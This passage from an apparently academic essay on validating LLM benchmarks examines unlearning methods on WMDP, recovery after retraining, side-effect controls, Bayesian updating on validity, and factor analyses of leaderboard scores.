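They then put each unlearned model into one of four classes, using CoFi alone and applying the rules in this order:

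- No-op: the shift is below 1.5 percent on every set.
- Globally destructive: the shift on general text is above 1 percent and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two shifts.
- Partially localized: the shift is larger on the forget set than on the adjacent set.
- Collateral dominant: the shift on the adjacent set is at least as large as on the forget set.

The 0.75 threshold was chosen after the results showed that no model on WMDP fell between 0.66 and 0.85. It suits these data and may need changing for others.

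### Results for twelve methods

The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP. Ataee and Triantafillou measured accuracy on adjacent material with virology, college biology and computer security questions from MMLU. The accuracy drops are percentages of the original accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Adaptive-RMU and SimNPO are variants of RMU and NPO, and gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on text the model should keep.

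| Method | Class | CoFi, forget | CoFi, adjacent | CoFi, general | Accuracy drop, forget | Accuracy drop, adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Obliviate | No-op | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.93% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| RSV | No-op | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.23% | −0.5% | 0.0% |
| RMU | Partially localized | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
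| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | Collateral dominant | 6.56% | 11.62% | 2.20% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |
| LoKU+FILA | Globally destructive | 14.21% | 14.41% | 12.20% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 2.81% | 4.69% | 11.40% | 55.1% | 59.0% |
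| SPUL | Globally destructive | 5.24% | 5.54% | 21.87% | 55.1% | 59.0% |

The last four methods have some of the largest drops on the forget set, but they also lowered accuracy on the general questions from 65.7 percent to between 24 and 27 percent, about chance. The models trained with gradient ascent and gradient difference each got 314 of the 1,273 biology questions and 528 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions right. We would expect identical totals if both models had started answering every question with the same letter.

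RMU is the only method classed as partially localized, and that classification is uncertain. The 95 percent intervals around its two CoFi values, 7.05 ± 0.32 and 6.04 ± 1.19, overlap. For biology alone, the shift is slightly smaller on the forget set than on the adjacent set in the paper's main results (5.98 versus 6.03 percent), but larger in its robustness checks (5.66 versus 4.81 percent).

A method's class also depends on the model. RMU was collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and a no-op on Qwen3-32B, whose WMDP scores it hardly changed. Researchers therefore need to check a method on any new model, even if this table lists it as clean.

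### Selective inside and selective outside

An intervention can be selective in its effect on answers without being selective inside the model. Ataee and Triantafillou compared the two kinds of selectivity across 12 methods by subtracting the adjacent-set value from the forget-set value, once for CoFi, the internal measure, and once for accuracy. The two differences were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.13). NPO, SimNPO, DPO and Adaptive-RMU all reduced accuracy more on the forget set but shifted the model's internals more on the adjacent set.

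With 12 methods, a correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true value between about −0.65 and 0.48, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of selectivity are unrelated. It does mean that neither can substitute for the other. DPO had the largest internal shift on adjacent material, at 17.82 percent, but reduced accuracy there by only 6.6 percent. Either the shift had little effect on answers, or the questions didn't detect the damage.

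Results from Qwen3-32B give some support to the idea that internal changes can have little effect on accuracy. Gradient ascent shifted the model's internal sensitivities enough to count as collateral dominant, but its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions moved only from 81.5 to 82.8 percent, and its accuracy on the other sets barely changed.

When validating a benchmark, we should rely more on the model's answers than on the internal measures, because the score depends on the answers. The internal measures can show that a model needs more testing. As Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge, nobody knows where in the weights a given piece of knowledge is, so they can't check whether CoFi finds the right place.

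### Collapsed models resist recovery

Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned the unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set, for about 60 steps, to test whether the knowledge came back. The scores in the table are averages over the biology and cybersecurity questions. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.0 percent.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of the loss recovered |
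|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.4% | 56.8% | 99% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.3% | 56.5% | 98% |
| NPO | 40.3% | 56.2% | 95% |
| SimNPO | 38.8% | 56.1% | 95% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 57.6% | 110% |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.5% | 24.6% | 3% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.7% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 25.8% | 0% |

This table doesn't show that the last three methods removed the knowledge for good, because these models can't answer general questions either. A model that always gives the same letter will keep scoring about 25 percent until something repairs its ability to answer, even if it still has the knowledge.

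The paper reports that methods with a larger internal shift on the forget set recovered more accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.65 over 11 models). The shares in the table suggest a simpler explanation, namely that methods that had lowered the score most had the most accuracy to regain. Every method that lowered the score without severely damaging the model lost nearly all of its effect. The retraining also reversed RMU's side effects, returning accuracy on the adjacent questions to the original 77.5 percent for biology and 75 percent for computer security.

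A collapsed model can sometimes recover. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on every set to between 24 and 30 percent. The same retraining then raised accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points to about 41 percent, recovering more than half of the loss. Gradient difference had left Zephyr-7B with the same scores on the forget set, but retraining restored only 0.3 points. Two models can therefore score the same on the forget set even though a short retraining restores far more accuracy in one than in the other.

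A fairer recovery test would be to train a collapsed model on unrelated material until it can answer general questions again, then ask it about the target knowledge. If its general accuracy doesn't recover, the test can't show whether the target knowledge is gone.

The kind of recovery test also matters. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (Ha, Park and Yoon, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a few images mostly failed to restore a class that an image classifier had unlearned. But the classifier's internal features for those images still formed a cluster. Averaging the features of a few images, or sometimes using just one image, was enough to rebuild the part of the final layer that recognises the class, and the classifier could then recognise it again.

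### Damage that average scores hide

Ha and colleagues also looked at where the side effects of unlearning were largest. Many methods kept high average accuracy on the classes the classifier was supposed to remember, which hid larger drops on the 2, 5 and 10 percent of retained images that most resembled the forgotten class.

Without any retained data, researchers can still measure the side effects of making a model forget a class. They alter images of the forgotten class until the images lie close to the boundary with other classes, then work out what the original model would have answered if the forgotten class had not been an option. Suppose the original model gives an altered image a 60 percent probability of being a cat, 30 percent dog and 10 percent fox. If the forgotten class is cats, the remaining probabilities should become 75 percent dog and 25 percent fox. The further the unlearned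 model's probabilities are from these values, the worse the side effect.

Language models can have similar gaps, which Myeongseob Ko and colleagues address in *Probing hidden knowledge holes in unlearned LLMs* (2025). Ataee and Triantafillou cite that paper when they argue that a general set alone can't reveal damage to neighbouring knowledge.

Damage too small to notice after one knowledge edit can build up over repeated edits. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) applied 1, 50 or 200 edits and measured the change in perplexity on other facts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it rises when the model assigns lower probability to correct statements. The table covers facts that have no link to the edited ones in a database of facts. The edited facts were chosen at random.

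| Method | 1 edit | 50 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +5.1 | +22.6 | +24.8 |
| MEND | +1.5 | +45.0 | +150.1 |
| ROME | +6.3 | +665.5 | +244.4 |
| MEMIT | +2.3 | +3.3 | +4.1 |

ROME and MEND did little damage with one edit but a great deal after 50. ROME's figure is lower at 200 edits than at 50, but both are so high that the model had probably lost much of its ability to state facts. MEMIT, which was designed for many edits, did far less damage. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that the best existing method severely affected 16.51 percent of unrelated facts. These methods are a few years old, and newer ones may accumulate less damage.

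Their results also suggest that edits mostly disturb facts that the model represents similarly to the edited one. Locality scores based on questions about the same subject can miss these changes. Researchers validating a benchmark can keep edits from accumulating by making and testing each one in a fresh copy of the model.

### Controls to run

No single control deals with every side effect, but most of the following need only a few more training runs and sets of questions.

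1. Choose the adjacent and general questions before the intervention. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that no adjacent question should need the knowledge being removed, and that the original model should score well above chance. They also check whether the adjacent material depends on the same sensitive weights as the forget set. In MUSE's books the two sets were similar in meaning. But in one of the two models they checked, the forget set shared slightly fewer of its most sensitive weights with the adjacent set than with general text, so they treat a clean result there as weaker evidence. Include the questions that the model represents most similarly to the target, since the damage is often worst there.
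2. Run a sham intervention, which is a change of the same kind and size aimed at something irrelevant. To test a biology benchmark, train one copy to forget maritime law, using the same method and number of steps, and check that the total change in its weights is about as large. If the biology score falls, some of the fall in the main experiment comes from the procedure. A random change of the same size is a cheaper but weaker sham.
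3. Try several strengths. At low strength, the target score should fall before the adjacent scores do. If all of them fall together at every strength, the method probably can't isolate the attribute in that model.
4. Use methods with different side effects, such as unlearning through activations, lowering the probability of answers, and leaving material out of training. For each method, divide the fall in the benchmark score by the loss of knowledge on an independent test. By the formula above, each ratio equals β + δ/α. Agreement across methods is good evidence for β, unless the methods share a side effect.
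5. Discard collapsed copies before running recovery tests. Besides general accuracy, check whether a copy gives one letter far more often than the others, and whether it can still predict ordinary text.
6. Compare the chance-corrected drops on the target and adjacent sets, and report the uncertainty in both.

### Working through the RMU figures

The drops of 48.4 and 27.9 percent for RMU are not corrected for guessing. The model started at 57.0 percent accuracy on the forget set, so falling to chance there would be a drop of only 56 percent. On the adjacent set, falling to chance would be a drop of 67 percent. Correcting for chance makes the two drops comparable.

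| Questions | Before | After RMU | Drop as a share of accuracy | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | 57.0% | 29.4% | 48.4% | 0.86 |
| Adjacent | 76.3% | 55.0% | 27.9% | 0.41 |
| General | 65.7% | 64.7% | 1.5% | 0.02 |

RMU removed about 86 percent of the model's margin over chance on the forget set and 41 percent on the adjacent set. How much of the 86 percent we should attribute to lost knowledge depends on how RMU's side effects combine with that loss.

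If side effects reduced the forget set's margin by the same 0.41 as the adjacent set's, subtracting them leaves a loss of 0.45. But if the damage makes the model give a random letter on a fixed share of all questions, it would multiply the margin by a constant factor instead. The adjacent set kept 0.59 of its margin, and the forget set kept 0.14. Dividing 0.14 by 0.59 gives 0.23, so the model would have lost 77 percent of its knowledge. Multiplication seems more realistic for disturbed letter-picking, but neither assumption has been tested here.

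The adjacent figure is also imprecise. The adjacent biology scores are all multiples of 2.5 percent and the computer security scores are multiples of 5, which suggests the sets have 40 and 20 questions. The paper reports results on much larger adjacent sets of 310 biology and virology questions and 100 computer security questions. ATU hardly changed anything, so we can use the ATU model in place of the original.

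| Larger adjacent set | ATU (almost unchanged) | RMU | Chance-corrected drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and virology | 199 of 310 | 188 of 310 | 0.09 |
| Computer security | 82 of 100 | 58 of 100 | 0.42 |

The loss in biology almost disappears. If we treat the two models' answers as independent samples, the difference of 11 questions is less than one standard error, while the loss in computer security is nearly four. Averaging the two subjects as before gives an adjacent drop of 0.29, so the estimated loss of target knowledge becomes 0.58 by subtraction or 0.81 by division.

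RMU's biology result is therefore considerably more specific to its target than the published average suggests, and a researcher validating a biology benchmark should analyse it separately. These estimates could change, because the example uses only one method at one strength and has no sham training.

### What the controls leave unidentified

Control questions on adjacent and general topics can reveal only side effects that spread beyond the target. For example, a model may refuse or lose track of the answer options only when a question contains specialist virology terms. Its benchmark score would fall, but its answers to the control questions would be unaffected.

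RMU raised the Llama model's perplexity by a factor of about 10,000 on text from the forget set and about 100 on the adjacent set, but didn't change it on general text. Merely lacking the knowledge would raise perplexity much less. When Glarou and Jaggi left medical pages out of training, perplexity on medical articles rose by a factor of only about 1.2. The models and texts differ, but a gap this large suggests that RMU disrupts the model when the topic comes up, in addition to any knowledge it removes. Comparing the forget and adjacent sets can't separate the disruption from the lost knowledge, because both affect the same questions.

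Whether worse performance on ordinary virology counts as a side effect is also a matter of judgement. Testing the model on more questions would measure the loss more precisely but would not settle this.

Two methods can remove the same amount of knowledge but different parts of it. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* describes this ambiguity for total cholesterol. The resulting models may then score differently on the benchmark even if neither method has side effects.

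Agreement between methods that work very differently reduces these doubts. If RMU, answer suppression and data ablation all lowered the benchmark score by about the same amount per unit of knowledge lost, a quirk of RMU's activations would be an unlikely explanation. But all three can also make a model less familiar with biological language. That familiarity may help a model exploit clues in the answer options, so losing it could explain some of the fall in score even if the methods agreed.

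## Deciding what a result says about the measure

An experiment with the controls in place produces a benchmark score, a manipulation check result, and scores on adjacent and general questions for each altered model. The conclusion depends on the combination of these results. The table covers experiments in which the researcher tried to lower an attribute and wrote down the prediction in advance.

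| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The check and the benchmark fall by about the predicted amounts, and other scores stay the same | The score depends on the attribute, in this model and over this range | Whether the attribute explains gaps between models |
| Only the directly trained question changes | The intervention changed one answer | Whether the benchmark is valid |
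| The score falls but returns after brief retraining | The score responds to what the model can readily express | Whether it responds to stored knowledge |
| Every score falls | The intervention damaged the model | Whether the benchmark is valid |
| Nothing moves, including the check | The intervention probably failed | Whether the benchmark is valid |
| The check falls and the benchmark does not | Some evidence against the benchmark | Whether the prediction was right |
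| The benchmark moves and the check does not | Something other than the attribute affects the score | Whether the attribute affects it too |

### How much a good result supports

Even the best outcome supports only a modest conclusion. *Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) shows that Borsboom and colleagues' causal definition of validity requires little if it accepts any effect of the attribute on the score. If intelligence slightly raises people's incomes, and people with higher incomes travel more for leisure, then an accurate survey of leisure travel would be a valid measure of intelligence under that definition.

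He also rejects the strictest reading, which requires that every change in the attribute change the score and that nothing else affect it. Even the best intelligence test would fail this standard, because it has a limited number of questions and its results also depend on motivation and mood. Any fixed standard between these extremes would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, so he concludes that a test is valid only for a particular purpose. For a benchmark, then, the size of the effect matters, and how large it must be depends on what people use the scores for.

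His main example is a score that can change when the attribute does not. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has seventeen questions, including some about sleep. A drug that only helps people sleep can lower a patient's score without relieving the depression, so the scale is a poor way to test such a drug. It may still be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another.

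The same applies to Schaeffer and colleagues' small models, which got nearly perfect scores on MATH by memorising its solutions. This result makes MATH a bad way to compare models when some developers may have trained on the questions, but it doesn't show that mathematical skill has no effect on MATH scores.

### Where to place the blame

A prediction about a benchmark assumes at least that the benchmark measures the attribute, that the intervention changed the attribute, and that the theory connecting them is right. If the score doesn't move as predicted, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the result doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

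If a researcher disables the weights that seem to matter for arithmetic and the model's score on a set of word problems stays the same, the model may be recalling similar problems instead of calculating, which would be a fault in the benchmark. The researcher may also have disabled the wrong weights. Or the model may use different weights for choosing an answer from a list than for writing out a calculation, in which case the researcher was wrong to treat arithmetic as a single ability.

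In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) discusses this problem for benchmarks whose scores do not correlate as theory predicts. He thinks researchers should often doubt the benchmark first, because machine learning has only recently begun to validate its tests carefully. That is reasonable for unaltered models, but when researchers have altered a model, a flawed intervention is often the more likely explanation, because the effects of unlearning often disappear after brief retraining.

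Researchers can narrow down the cause of an unexpected result by varying one element at a time. If an intervention lowers scores on four independent biology tests but not on the benchmark, the benchmark is the most likely problem. If scores on the benchmark and the other tests all fall under two interventions but not under a third, the third probably failed. If several methods change the model's answers to direct questions but none changes its results on the tests expected to shift with those answers, the theory behind that expectation may be wrong.

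### How strongly to revise a belief

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the reliability of the intervention matters. Suppose a researcher initially thinks a benchmark is as likely to be valid as not. If the benchmark is valid, its score falls with probability 0.9 if the attribute changed and 0.1 if it didn't. If the benchmark is invalid, its score falls with probability 0.3 either way, because the training might damage something else that the score depends on.

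Let w be the probability that the intervention changes the attribute. The probability that a valid benchmark's score stays put is 0.1w + 0.9(1 − w), and for an invalid benchmark it is 0.7. If w is 0.4, the first figure is 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, the researcher's belief that the benchmark is valid should become

0.58 / (0.58 + 0.70) ≈ 0.45.

The failed prediction has barely changed the researcher's belief. If w is instead 0.95, the probability for a valid benchmark is 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14, and the belief drops to 0.14 / 0.84, or about 0.17.

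| Probability that the intervention works | Belief in validity if the score stays put | Belief in validity if the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.17 | 0.74 |

If the intervention is 25 percent reliable, the experiment provides no information. If it is less reliable than that, an unchanged score should slightly raise the researcher's confidence in the benchmark, since a valid benchmark's score shouldn't change when the attribute hasn't.

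A fall in the score never raises the belief that the benchmark is valid above 0.75, even if the intervention always works, because an invalid benchmark's score falls 30 percent of the time. Reducing side effects raises this limit. If an invalid benchmark's score fell only 5 percent of the time, a fall after an intervention that works 95 percent of the time would raise the belief to 0.86 / 0.91, or about 0.95. Researchers can therefore learn more from a fall by controlling side effects, and more from an unchanged score by making sure the intervention worked.

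A manipulation check helps show whether the intervention changed the attribute. Suppose the intervention works 40 percent of the time, and the check indicates a loss in 90 percent of the cases where the attribute changed and 20 percent of those where it didn't. When the check indicates a loss, the probability that the intervention worked rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75 percent, and an unchanged benchmark score then lowers the probability that the benchmark is valid to 30 percent. If the check instead indicated a loss in 60 percent of the cases where the attribute didn't change, those probabilities would be 50 percent and 42 percent.

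### Checking the check

The researcher therefore needs to know how often the check is wrong, which depends on the check's own validity. Short-answer virology questions have their own test pathway, and a model that has learned to give vague answers will fail them too. A third test used to validate the check would also need validating.

The reasoning is less circular than it looks, because the check only has to detect that one copy of a model knows less virology than another. That is easier than ranking models from different developers, which people expect the benchmark to do. Researchers can reduce the circularity further by finding out some things about the model without relying on a test.

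A researcher can invent a virus and its properties, so that no model knows about it beforehand. The researcher can then teach these facts to one copy of a model but not another, and see whether the test tells the copies apart. The untaught copy shows how many questions a model can get right without knowing the facts, and the taught copy shows how many a model still gets wrong after studying them. This calibrates a question format, but it doesn't show that a particular set of real virology questions covers the subject well.

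**Models trained without the data.** A model trained on filtered data should be ignorant of the removed topic, whatever it scores. The researcher can give the proposed check to this model and to one trained on everything, and see whether the check tells them apart. O'Brien and colleagues' Verified Cloze questions would pass this test, but only narrowly, because even the unfiltered model did poorly on them. This approach works only as well as the filter, whose word list also partly defines what counts as virology.

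If three checks each wrongly report a loss 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But if there is a 10 percent chance of a shared fault that makes all three wrong, such as a change in how the model picks answer letters, they will be wrong together at least 10 percent of the time. Three multiple-choice tests are therefore much weaker evidence than a multiple-choice test, a written answer and a practical task that depends on the fact, such as Slocum and colleagues' request for code to run a smart oven.

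These approaches work best together. A researcher can use invented facts and filtered models to estimate how often each check is wrong, then apply the most reliable checks to a model that has unlearned something. As with any exam, someone still has to judge whether the questions are about virology.

### Whether models have attributes to measure

Borsboom and colleagues also require the attribute to exist. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too strong for language models. A model may behave in ways that resemble human reasoning or moral judgment, but he finds it unclear what it would mean for the model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute. He considers three replies a defender of the causal account might give.

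The defender could point to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts. Freiesleben answers that the field's results so far mostly concern narrow things, such as particular places, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and that it would need to link internal structures reliably to complex capabilities.

The defender could also accept that models have no such attributes and stop describing benchmarks as measures of capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

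Finally, the defender could treat a capability as just the corresponding behaviour. But a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks does not cause its behaviour on tasks about other people's beliefs. Freiesleben argues that without causes, the account ends up much like Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations.

Freiesleben prefers to start from a network that sets out how reasoning should relate to specific tasks and to other capabilities, perhaps borrowing from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. A researcher would then build a benchmark for each task, combine the benchmarks into a weighted score for reasoning, and check whether scores across a leaderboard correlate as expected. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Borsboom objects that psychology's networks are too loose. Freiesleben replies that the problem may be the difficulty of testing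 the same people on many constructs, whereas researchers can easily give one model many more tests.

A causal realist has a good answer for some attributes. O'Brien and colleagues changed how much a model knew about virology by removing documents from its training text, which didn't require knowing where the model stores that knowledge. The two unlearned copies of Zephyr-7B scored the same but recovered very differently after retraining, so they presumably differed in some internal state that their scores didn't reveal.

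Freiesleben could reply that recovery after retraining is another observable relation, which a good network would include. The dispute is then about whether "virology" names one thing. A model's knowledge of virology may consist of thousands of separate facts, each affecting the answers to a few questions. In that case, removing that knowledge removes many small causes of the model's answers, and the score samples them. We can be realists about each fact without thinking that a single quantity underlies them all.

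The realist position is harder to defend for reasoning. Kim and colleagues tried to disable ten separate abilities, but their results gave no clear evidence that the model had ten separable abilities. Christ and colleagues had more success with arithmetic, a fairly narrow skill. The realist therefore has a stronger case for knowledge of specified facts than for the broad capabilities that Freiesleben discusses.

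### What an intervention adds to each account

To a causal realist, a successful intervention is the most direct evidence that the attribute affects the score. It is also evidence that the attribute exists, especially if the same change affects scores on several dissimilar tests. But these results could also occur if the intervention changed many small causes together.

For someone who defines capabilities by a network of relations, an intervention tests links that leaderboard correlations can't test well. If researchers weaken a model's working memory with only small side effects and its reasoning scores fall, then working memory and reasoning scores are related even when the rest of the model stays nearly the same. Cronbach and Meehl included experiments in their networks, so testing links this way extends their account. Freiesleben himself notes that if causal structures exist, we should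 expect systematic correlations among their consequences.

On the inferential view, the experiment supports one assumption in an argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the conclusion. Suppose a developer wants to conclude from a low virology score that it is safe to release a model. An intervention could support the assumption that the score falls when knowledge does. It would not support the separate assumption that a model with little stored knowledge is harmless when a user gives it a search tool.

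Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the causal and inferential accounts as complementary, with the causal account describing what validity is and the inferential account describing how people can come to know about it. That division seems right for these experiments, because researchers who disagree about whether a model has an attribute can still agree that a score changed when the training data did, and on how far this supports a particular use of the score.

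### Differences in the laboratory and on a leaderboard

All the interventions compare versions of one model, whereas people mostly use benchmarks to compare different models. Researchers study the differences between models largely with factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables that could explain the correlations among many scores. They usually find that one factor dominates.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a related method, principal component analysis, to 19 models' scores on five well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems.

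| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 groups of tasks | 72% of the variation that the fitted factors explain |

In human test results, the first component typically explains 40 to 60 percent of the variance. The figures for models are a problem for Freiesleben's procedure, because a leaderboard on which nearly all scores rise together will rarely show that two capabilities are unrelated. If researchers always blamed the benchmark for this, they would have to reject almost all benchmarks.

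A dominant factor doesn't show that models have one general ability. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical factor from a causal one, and lists reasons why models' scores would rise together even without one general ability. Developers train models on overlapping collections of internet text, design each model to improve on earlier ones, and optimise for known benchmarks. He reports that the largest component's share of the variance fell from 92 percent among eight models released in 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among four released from September 2024. He treats this as suggestive because the sample is so small. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the largest component would still explain about 60 percent of the variance on average.

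Kearns argues that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for model size. The logarithm of the number of weights accounted for 47 percent of the variation in that factor. When Kearns fitted a statistical model that included size and allowed scores to rise along an S-shaped curve, the factor split into two that explained 41 and 36 percent. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave nearly the same result, 41 and 37 percent, so the split can't be due to including size. Removing the effect of size from each score separately lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern. Kearns describes the analysis as purely observational and suggests intervening on models' internal circuits as a next step.

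In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. They fitted one general factor and, for each of six benchmarks, a separate factor for what that benchmark's items have in common beyond the general factor. They estimated that the general factor rises by 1.05 on its own scale with a tenfold increase in a model's number of weights. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52, and the other five changed by between −0.08 and 0.13.

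Larger models therefore do better on most of these benchmarks mainly because of what the benchmarks share. The factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, hardly changed with size, but it was 1.82 higher in models marked as using a chat template, a format for conversations that usually goes with instruction training. These models also scored 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, though that estimate varied a lot when Hardy and colleagues resampled the questions.

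Leaderboard models that differ in biology usually differ in size and tuning as well, whereas an intervention aims to change biology alone. We can use the intervention to estimate how much the score would change if only biology changed, and the leaderboard to see what tends to differ between models with different scores.

Differences between individuals and changes within one individual can go in opposite directions. People who type fast tend to make fewer errors than slow typists, but any one person makes more errors by typing faster. This distinction underlies the dispute between Borsboom and colleagues and Weinberger over whether a real cause must act within individuals. For language models, the effect within one model is easier to establish, and researchers need further evidence to connect it to the ranking of models.

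How much of the score gap between two models comes from an attribute can be estimated by combining the effect measured by intervention with an independent estimate of how much the models differ in that attribute. Suppose two models score 80 and 70 percent on a biology benchmark. Interventions on the stronger model suggest that its biology knowledge adds 40 points to its score, and short-answer questions suggest that the weaker model knows 95 percent as much biology. Knowledge then explains about 0.05 × 40 = 2 points of the 10-point gap, and the other 8 come from something else, even though the benchmark clearly responds to biology knowledge.

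This assumes that the effect is the same size in both models. Larroulet Philippi notes that researchers don't take an anxiety scale validated in France to be valid in Chile, and they should be just as careful about carrying a result from one model to another. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models. Researchers could start with entries that share a base model, because these probably differ in fewer ways.

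The top of the ranking needs the most careful interpretation. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, only one of the models in the top 1 percent stayed there, though about 90 percent stayed in the top tenth. The order of the best models therefore depends heavily on the scoring method, though the general factor isn't necessarily the better guide.

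A more direct test would be to close the gap in knowledge and see whether the gap in scores closes too. The researcher could train the weaker model on biology textbooks until it does as well as the stronger one on the short-answer questions, and give a control copy the same amount of training on another subject. If the weaker model's benchmark score rises from 70 to about 80 and the control's does not, the original gap was probably due to knowledge. If the weaker model's score rises only to 72, the stronger model's lead came mostly from something other than knowledge of biology.
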